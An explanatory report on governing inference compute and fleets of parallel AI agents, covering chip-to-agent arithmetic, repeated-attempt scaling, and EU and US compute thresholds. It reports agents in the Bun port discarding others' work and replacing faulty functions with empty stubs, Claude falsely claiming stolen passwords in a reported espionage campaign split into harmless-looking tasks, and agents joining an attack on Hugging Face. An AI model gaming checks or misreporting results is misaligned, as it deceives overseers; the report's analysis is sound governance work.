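# Governing access to large-scale inference compute and to fleets of parallel AI agents

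## What inference compute is, and how it becomes a number of agents

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained AI model, rather than to train it. A company with enough of it can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each working on its own task. Governments, cloud companies and AI companies can control who gets this power and what they do with it through export licences, customer checks, usage limits, and rules for the agents themselves. Most of these controls rely on some estimate of how many agents a given quantity of chips can run, which is harder to determine than the number of chips.

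### Training, inference and agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides the making and use of a model into three stages. In pre-training, a developer teaches the model to predict text. In post-training, the developer refines it with feedback. In deployment, customers use it. The first two stages are training, which a developer largely completes before release. Deployment is inference, which uses compute for every request. The division between training and inference is not exact, because developers also run models during post-training to generate data for further training.

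A model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce one, a chip does arithmetic with the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Each active parameter costs one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter, plus a further amount that grows with the length of the text, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) sets out. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.)

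An agent instance is one running copy of a model that pursues a task through repeated steps. The model writes a command, a tool such as a web browser or code interpreter carries it out, and the result goes into the text the model reads next. This loop continues until the task ends or someone stops it. "Copy" is used loosely, because many instances share one set of parameters on the same chips, and each has only its own context, the running record of its instructions, results and reasoning. A fleet is many agent instances working at the same time for one person or organisation, whether or not they communicate.

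### The supply chain

Five parties supply or use the compute that agents run on. A chip maker designs and sells the chips. A data-centre operator houses, powers and cools them. A compute provider rents them out. A model provider hosts a model on them and sells access, usually by the token. A deployer sets agents to work on its behalf.

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
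| Chip maker | Its buyers and the number of chips each one bought | Future sales and support; ordinarily nothing on a chip it has already sold |
| Data-centre operator | Power draw, network traffic volume, whose equipment stands in the building | Power or network for a rack or a hall |
| Compute provider | Billing details, hours of chip use, the rough type of workload | A customer's machines or its whole account |
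| Model provider | Accounts, prompts, outputs, tokens used | One account or access key, or a model for everybody |
| Deployer | The task, the tools and the passwords it gave its agents | One agent or the entire fleet |

Researchers have studied the compute provider most. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can probably tell training from inference, and add up the compute a customer consumes, using billing records and basic data on hardware use that they already hold. Providers can't learn more detailed facts, such as which data went into a training run, unless they can inspect the customer's code and data. Heim, Fist and colleagues say that reliably telling training from inference when a customer tries to evade detection is still an open problem.

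Their definition of a compute provider leaves out companies that sell access to ready-made models, which is an important gap for fleets. A deployer that buys tokens from a model provider has no relationship with the cloud company. The cloud company just has one very large customer, the model provider, whose chips are busy around the clock, and it cannot tell whether one person or ten thousand are behind that activity.

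In practice, one company can also fill several of the five roles. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), whereas Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own vast numbers of chips. When one company fills several roles, there may be no outsider who can see its usage. Heim and colleagues therefore want any duties on compute providers to cover internal supply too, so that an AI company cannot avoid them by not naming itself as a customer.

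### From chips to agents

A simple formula converts a pool of chips into a number of agents:

**number of agents = (peak FLOP per second × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)**

The numerator is the computation the whole pool actually delivers, and the denominator is the computation one agent needs each second to keep generating text.

A pool of 750 chips of the H100 class, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, falls just under the 12-million licence threshold in US export policy. Each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at its peak, so at 10% utilisation the pool delivers about 7.4 × 10¹⁶. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an agent that writes 50 tokens per second needs 10¹³ operations per second. The pool can therefore run about 7,400 such agents at once, or about ten per chip.

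All of these inputs are illustrative. AI companies seldom publish the size of their models, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* could only place GPT-5 somewhere between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. The same analysis put utilisation between 5% and 30%. Varying just these two inputs across those ranges, with the 750 chips and the 50 tokens per second held fixed, moves the answer a long way:

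| Active parameters | 5% utilisation | 10% utilisation | 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 7,400 | 14,900 | 44,600 |
| 100 billion | 3,700 | 7,400 | 22,300 |
| 300 billion | 1,200 | 2,500 | 7,400 |

The largest figure is 36 times the smallest, and the chips are the same.

Utilisation is low because a language model generates tokens one at a time, and the chips must fetch its parameters from memory again for each one. This leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time. Providers reduce the idle time by batching, so that one fetch serves many users at once. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, total output rises until about 870 users share the rack. Beyond that point arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding users slows each user's output without raising the total.

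The faster each agent runs, the fewer agents a given amount of compute can support. Fifty tokens per second is within the range of roughly 30 to 60 that Epoch AI found for commercial services in spring 2026, but a deployer in a hurry could choose fewer, faster agents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of its model at 500 words per second by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. By the formula, the same chips could run more than ten million copies at 50 tokens per second.

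### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only output tokens. A model must first process its input, a stage called prefill, and agents read far more than they write. In the recorded coding sessions behind *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware benchmark from Artificial Analysis, the average request has about 27,000 input tokens, while the median output is about 150 tokens.

Caching removes much of that burden. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a "KV cache" so that it does not have to process the same text again. An agent's context mostly repeats from one step to the next, with a little added at the end, so a system that keeps the cache only has to process the new part.

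But the cache competes with the model's parameters for the fast memory attached to the chips. On Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes of cache for an 8,000-token context, which scales to roughly 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. At that length, the ten agents per chip from the worked example would fill more than half of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with context alone, even though Kimi K2.6 is designed to compress the cache. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a system that runs out of memory capacity can leave both its arithmetic units and its memory bandwidth underused. For this reason, *How much AI inference can we do?* treats a count based on FLOP as an upper bound and a count based on memory as a lower one, with real systems in between.

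Context length alone can change the number of agents by more than the full range in the table above. Epoch AI estimated what the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce running Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens per second per agent, the minimum speed in that analysis, that is about 170, 50 and 4 agents per chip. The drop is probably too steep for real agents, because the analysis treats every request as a single turn and so leaves out the savings from reusing the previous step's cache.

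Omitting the time agents spend waiting for their tools has the opposite effect. The median wait is about a second per call in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. A waiting agent needs no computation, so the chips can serve other agents, but its cache stays in memory unless the system moves it elsewhere.

### Published estimates and measured chips

The formula gives a result close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. In late 2025, Epoch put the chips that OpenAI used for inference at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. Ten agents per chip would mean nearly 5 million agents, writing about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion. Half of Epoch's method is the same arithmetic with similar inputs, so some agreement is expected. The other half is a better check because it started from an estimated 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day and also arrived at around 20 trillion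 tokens.

Epoch then converted tokens into "digital workers", a step that adds uncertainty. If a person thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours, that is 240,000 tokens a day, and OpenAI's output equals that of 80 million people. A second estimate, based on how many tokens GPT-5 used in tests by the research organisation METR on software tasks that take a person an hour, gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch called the calculation speculative, and it covers only tasks that the models can already do.

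A digital worker in this sense is a quantity of work, while an agent instance is a running process. One instance that writes 50 tokens per second continuously produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which equals 18 workers by the first conversion and between half a worker and five by the second. Ord gives another reason to distinguish the two. If a model becomes more capable by using 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can run only 1% as many tasks at once. The estimate that a company could run "millions" of copies on its training chips, which Ord takes from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, would fall accordingly.

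Epoch AI now puts OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with about half of its compute that year going to inference. At ten agents per chip, that half could run between 8 and 9 million agents. An October 2026 estimate by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, covers the whole world and is based on memory capacity rather than computing power. By that estimate, the memory shipped through 2027 could hold 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents running on efficient open models.

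The number of agents measured on actual hardware can be much lower than the formula predicts. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds simultaneous agents until the system misses a speed or delay target. With the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, at 30 tokens per second. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. At that speed, and with its other inputs unchanged, the formula predicts 16 or 17 agents, about 12 times the measured number.

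Some of the shortfall may reflect how the systems were set up. NVIDIA, which has newer chips to sell, tuned the GB300 system itself, whereas Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and warns that it may be capable of more. But memory also explains much of the shortfall. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the H200 was competitive on cost with few users but couldn't keep up with many, because it lacks the memory and has to move caches to slower storage. On these figures, 750 chips could run about 1,000 agents or about 43,000, depending on the chips' generation. The formula gives an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is likely to be too high for long-running agents on older chips.

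### The pool and the fleet

There are therefore two separate things to control. One is the pool of compute, the physical chips in particular buildings that someone bought, powers and rents out. Restricting the pool limits how many agents anyone can run, whatever the agents are doing, but that limit rises as software gets more out of the same chips. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and part of that fall comes from such software improvements.

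The other object is the fleet, which consists of the running instances, their instructions, their tools and the deployer they act for. A fleet has no fixed location. Its deployer may own no chips, can spread it over several providers, and can move it between them by changing an access key. An order to stop one harmful agent applies to the fleet, and the cloud company that rents out the chips usually cannot carry out the order without cutting off everyone else who uses the same model on the same machines.

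## What running many agents at once adds

A pool of chips that can run 7,400 agents usually gives its owner less than 7,400 times the output of one agent, whether the agents all attempt the same task until one succeeds or split a large task among themselves. But the expected number of rare failures grows in direct proportion to the number of agents, because each agent adds another chance for one to occur.

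### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of k independent attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

**success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, then 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 300 attempts give 95%. By this formula, anyone with enough compute can get a weak agent to perform like a strong one by running it many times.

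*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this works by giving models up to 10,000 attempts at mathematics and programming problems and counting the problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. This was a large gain, but the formula, starting from 15.9%, predicts 82% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 250. With Gemma-2B, a very small model, the share of competitive programming problems solved rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, where the formula predicts 86%.

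The formula fails here because 15.9% is an average over easy bugs and bugs that the model almost never fixes. Suppose a model solves 2 of 100 tasks half the time and never solves the other 98. Its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at each task will solve 2 tasks, not the 63 that the formula gives.

Using several different models helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each made eight attempts at 280 chains of 20 coding requests. All ten models failed on 44 of the chains on the first attempt, whereas the expected number would be 0.2 if failures were independent. Every model failed on 19 of the chains on all eight attempts. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% if the positions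 were independent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game, were also wrong together far more often than if their errors were independent, mostly because the same situations were hard for all of them.

One way to correct the formula is to replace k with an "effective number of attempts", which *UpSkill* (2026) describes as crude but useful. Survey statisticians calculate it as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical ones. At ρ = 0.1, 100 attempts count as about nine, which lowers the chance of success in the 1% example from 63% to about 9%. At that correlation, the effective number never exceeds ten, however many attempts are made.

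Someone also has to pick out the right answer from the many attempts. In tests by Brown and colleagues on a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts, and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when they picked one answer by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the most any method improved over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

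An imperfect check limits how accurate the accepted answers can be, however many agents run. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines checks that let some wrong answers through, such as incomplete software tests. Suppose one attempt in 100 is right, and the check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about five wrong answers for each right one, so only about 17% of accepted answers are right. Adding more AI judges may not fix this. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), if the judges share blind spots, adding more can even make a wrong answer more likely to get through.

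Repetition therefore helps most on tasks where success can be checked easily and with certainty. Many attacks on computers meet this condition. For example, an attacker can try a stolen password and see whether it opens the account. Defenders often have no such check. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, though unevenly. On a test of investigating security incidents, however, Claude Opus 4.8 earned most of its points for less than $0.80 per question, and spending more brought no meaningful improvement.

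### One long attempt or many short ones

An operator can also spend extra compute on a single agent that works for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this on cyberattack tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). It let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady improvement requires exponentially more compute.

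AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain from using more tokens by how long tasks take a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of solving cyber tasks that take about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of solving tasks that take about 14 hours.

AISI also built a simulated corporate network that takes an attacker 32 steps to get through. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. The best run in that study completed 22 steps. AISI later reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The repeated-attempt formula is more trustworthy here because the 30% success rate comes from this one task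 instead of an average over many. At that rate, five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one complete success.

All of these budget increases went to one agent at a time, so a limit on the number of agents would not have prevented them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several short ones. It gave six models a fixed budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per task, depending on the test, and calculated what the success rate would be if one attempt used the whole budget or if ten attempts shared it.

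| Test | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The ten attempts count as a success if any one of them is right. The two largest gains therefore depend on a perfect judge to pick out the right answer, which a real user would rarely have for those questions. On the other three tests, where the agent uses software tools, splitting the budget added only 3 to 6 points.

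Splitting a token budget across several attempts can also hurt performance, because a short attempt may run out of tokens before it makes progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one, although the sample had only 12 problems. Opus 4.6 also did worse with ten attempts on TerminalBench. The comparison did not include cyber tasks, so it is unclear whether an attacker with a fixed budget would do better with one long attempt or ten short ones.

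### Dividing the work

Agents can also take different parts of one job. The limit on this is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for parallel processors. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n workers and the rest must happen in sequence, then:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)**

If 90% of a job can be done in parallel, 1,000 agents finish it only about ten times faster than one agent, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before.

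| Share of the work that is parallel | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Amdahl's law gives an optimistic estimate of how much parallel agents can speed up a task, because it assumes that they can divide the work without overhead. Each agent has its own context, so it has to condense its information into messages, and the other agents use tokens to read them.

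*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group in 260 configurations across six sets of tasks, keeping the tools, instructions and total compute the same. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a group under a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the previous one, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower. Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent that could already solve more than 45% of the tasks.

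Groups of agents can also amplify errors. By the measure Kim and colleagues used, the amplification was 17.2 times when agents worked separately and then pooled their results, and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, so these figures are a better guide to which tasks suit a group than to how any particular fleet will perform.

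Other controlled comparisons are less favourable to groups. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested five group designs on questions that require several linked facts, using three families of models. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, the single agent matched or beat the groups, except when its ability to use its own context had degraded enough. *PACE* (2026) pooled results from many studies. In 360 comparisons with a single agent that could sample several answers, groups trailed by about 5 percentage points on average and did better in only 24%. In comparisons that controlled for thinking tokens or iterations, the gap was about 1 point. Exceptions include one study in which agents that debated or combined their answers beat repeated sampling by 1 to 3 points on a knowledge test.

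These experiments hold compute fixed, which is the right comparison for an engineer choosing a design. But someone who gains access to a larger pool can give each of 100 agents the full amount, using 100 times as much compute. The experiments suggest that much of the reported advantage of groups comes from the extra compute they use, but they do not show that the extra compute is useless. They also mostly measure accuracy, whereas a deployer may want a fleet because it finishes sooner.

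### The port of Bun

A software project from May 2026 shows what a fleet can do on a task that suits it. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude agents to translate that code into Rust, which rules out many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of one of Anthropic's own models.

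He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. At the peak, four ran at once with 16 agents each, or 64 agents in total. One agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. A first compilation pass found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 agents.

Within about two minutes of the first full run, several agents were issuing commands that hid or discarded other agents' unsaved work. Sumner didn't have enough disk space to give every agent its own copy of the project, so he made four copies and banned the commands. Later, some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. One slow search command could also freeze the disk for minutes, holding up every agent.

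The work used 690 million output tokens and about 78 billion input tokens, most of them from cache, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. One agent writing 50 tokens per second continuously would need about 160 days to produce that output. By that rough estimate, 64 agents finished about 15 times faster than one would have. Under Amdahl's law, that speedup implies that about 95% of the job could be done in parallel. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the initial translation at about two days. Most of the remaining time went into making the code compile and pass its tests.

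Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year. There is independent evidence that the result works well enough to use. Willison (2026) inspected his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found signs of the new version of Bun inside it. The port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that did not depend on the language it was written in, an advantage few projects share.

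### Rare failures in a large fleet

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something seriously harmful in any one run, such as deleting a customer's database. A person who uses it ten times a day would wait about 27 years, on average, for it to happen. A fleet that makes 300,000 runs a day should expect it three times a day:

**expected harmful acts = number of runs × chance per run**

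The 7,400 agents from the worked example would reach 300,000 runs a day if each run took about 35 minutes.

Testing before release will probably miss a failure this rare. A developer who makes 10,000 test runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, which is a full day's work for the whole fleet. The test runs would also have to resemble real use.

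Shared blind spots cluster failures in time without reducing their expected number, although they do reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. If all the agents react badly to the same unusual input, months may pass without a failure before thousands occur within an hour. Agents that communicate can also draw each other into a harmful act, as in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

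Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that when many parties run the same agent, and that agent searches for solutions partly at random, the chance that one copy finds the best solution increases, and so does the chance that one finds a loophole and breaks a critical constraint.

### Espionage and influence operations

*Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The operators presented the work as legitimate security testing and split it into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points in each intrusion.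 If that is accurate, the fleet mainly let a few people pursue many targets at once.

Outsiders have not been able to confirm much of this. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same intruders. Anthropic also did not explain how it arrived at 80% to 90%, and it sells AI for cyber defence, which gives it a reason to stress the threat. However, it also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

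*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of agents can matter in itself in public debate, because people judge what is normal or popular partly by how many others seem to agree. A single operator could run thousands of accounts, each with its own history and style, and have them test messages on real users and repeat the ones that work. These accounts would not post identical text, which often exposed older networks of fake accounts. The paper predicts that they would create a false impression of consensus, and it recommends that platforms look for coordinated behaviour and offer stronger proof that an account belongs to a human.

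The operations found so far are much smaller. In *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model to run more than 100 fake political personas and decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The case shows that one operator can automate the management of such a network. It is weak evidence about the effect on opinion, because nobody measured that effect and a more successful network might also be better at avoiding detection.

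### Compute, agents or actions

The number of agents is a poor basis for a rule in most cases. One agent can make ten attempts in a row in place of ten agents making one each, and AISI's results show that a single agent can do much more with a larger budget. Influence operations are the main exception, because the harm comes from how many separate people appear to be involved. Even then, the relevant number is the number of accounts, since one agent can run several.

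Compute is harder to disguise in this way, and it limits an operator's total number of attempts and runs. Osogami nevertheless objects to relying on it because the capability gained from a given amount of inference varies with the model and the task, several parties can run the same agent in parallel, and one run can reuse stored results from another. Harmful runs can also cost less than harmless ones. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, 100 long attempts at a hacking task cost about $1,000. A threshold between $1,000 and $165,000 would catch the port of Bun but miss the hacking attempts.

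Osogami proposes limiting the number of consecutive actions an agent may take on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, a regulator could allow T, raising the limit step by step. This would restrict a single agent with a huge budget, but a fleet could stay under the limit by passing a long job from one instance to the next. A single action can also start a program that does thousands of things.

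A limit on compute makes most sense for the largest operators, because the total number of runs determines how often rare failures occur. Enforcing a rule against a specific harm requires counting the actions that can cause it across the whole fleet, such as payments, messages to strangers or log-ins to other people's systems. Compute providers ordinarily cannot see those actions, so model providers and deployers would have to count them.

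## Legal thresholds based on compute, and why inference escapes them

Lawmakers who use compute to decide which AI models need special rules have counted the compute used in training. A developer who exceeds a fixed number of training operations takes on extra duties. The compute customers later use to run the model does not count, so any number of agents can run on a model just below the threshold without triggering those duties.

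### How a training threshold works

The main example in force is the EU AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The closest US equivalent was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office (Caputo, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025). California's AI safety law, SB 53, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, along with one for the company's revenue.

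A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The usual rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data. Osogami applies it to Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or four times the EU threshold. Running the finished model takes a third as much compute per token, because it skips the calculations for adjusting the parameters.

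The Biden order also covered data centres that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100 chips. Such a site could run about a million agents, by the formula for converting chips to agents. But the duties in the order depended on the site's capacity, not on how many agents ran there. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU and US thresholds with the UK's emerging code of practice and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

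The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, but the Commission has to notice the model first. Caputo expects regulators to rely mostly on the threshold in practice, because the EU's AI Office lacks the resources to examine every general-purpose model.

### Whether the EU has changed its threshold

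The amendments of 27 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, left the Act's threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. They delayed many duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

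Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, though those criteria would matter most for a capable model below the threshold. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (April 2026), experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

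The Commission also publishes guidelines on which models the rules cover. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its *General FAQ* about the guidelines gives the same 10²⁵ figure. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, but that is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, when the Commission first published them, so it is weak evidence of a revision.

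### Extra inference after release

Ord argues that the effect of inference on these thresholds depends on where developers spend it. If they spend it on deployed models, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he gives a rule of thumb for the exchange rate, with both kinds of compute expressed in powers of ten:

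**effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference**

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times its normal inference scores 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It should perform about as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above both the EU and the former US thresholds. To match a model at the EU threshold, it would need only about 27 times its normal inference. The 0.7 factor is based on estimates ranging from 0.5 to 1, so the true multiple could be anywhere from 10 to 100.

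Developers have other ways to get a capable model under a training threshold. Ansari lists three from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model that is already trained. All three require training or modifying a model, but extra inference does not, so a customer can run it without the developer's involvement.

The exchange rate is unlikely to hold across all tasks or for very large multiples. Gemma-2B, for example, still failed on most competitive programming problems after 10,000 attempts. Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau, but points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The evidence is imperfect because o3 and o1-mini are different models, and some of the improvement may come from better training.

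Ord's more worrying case is a user who spends 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important tasks. Few people could afford to do this for every task, but someone who wants help with one weapon or one break-in would only need to do it for a few.

### Extra inference during training

Developers can also use inference to make the next model better. They have a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which improved by learning from its own searches through possible moves. Much of the benefit of those searches became part of the model and took no extra compute to use. The final version had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, and without it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player.

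Under the EU Act, this inference does count, because it is part of training. But Ord is concerned that a company could improve its best model several times before any regulator looked at it, because he reads the threshold as leading to oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites work by Pistillo which instead concludes that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what this would require for inference.

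It is uncertain whether repeated cycles of this kind would work as well for language models as they did for Go, and Ord noted in October 2025 that no AI company was known to have managed it. His argument about timing does not depend on matching the success in Go, because any substantial improvement before release has the same effect.

### Counting inference against training compute

One response, which Caputo discusses, is to add deployment compute to the total that decides whether a model is covered. This would make a model's legal status depend on how much people use it. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the EU threshold after generating 45 trillion tokens, even if it had only given short answers to simple questions. Ord's earlier essay identifies the underlying problem, which is that including inference would shift the thresholds from regulating dangerous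 objects to regulating dangerous uses.

Caputo also suggests requiring cloud companies to track a model's inference compute and tell a regulator when it exceeds the model's training compute by some margin, unless the customer is authorised or trusted. The regulator could then investigate. Caputo does not specify the margin or the period over which to count inference compute.

Suppose the margin is zero and the model has 100 billion active parameters and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Each token costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so inference overtakes training after 5 × 10¹³ tokens, or 50 trillion. The time this takes depends on who is running the model:

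| Who runs the model | Time to reach 50 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| 7,400 agents at 50 tokens per second | A little over 4 years |
| 100,000 agents at 50 tokens per second | 116 days |
| A service with OpenAI's estimated output in late 2025 | 2.5 days |

The duty would therefore flag a popular chatbot almost at once, but a large private fleet only after months or years. A regulator could exempt well-known services as trusted parties and count each customer separately. A monthly count would then flag only customers with more than about 386,000 agents running continuously. An attacker could make a million hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each, for around $10 million, before reaching 50 trillion tokens.

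Tying the limit to training compute would also give a small model and a much larger, more capable one the same allowance of tokens if they had been trained on the same amount of data. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes 2, so the number of parameters cancels out, and inference compute equals training compute once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

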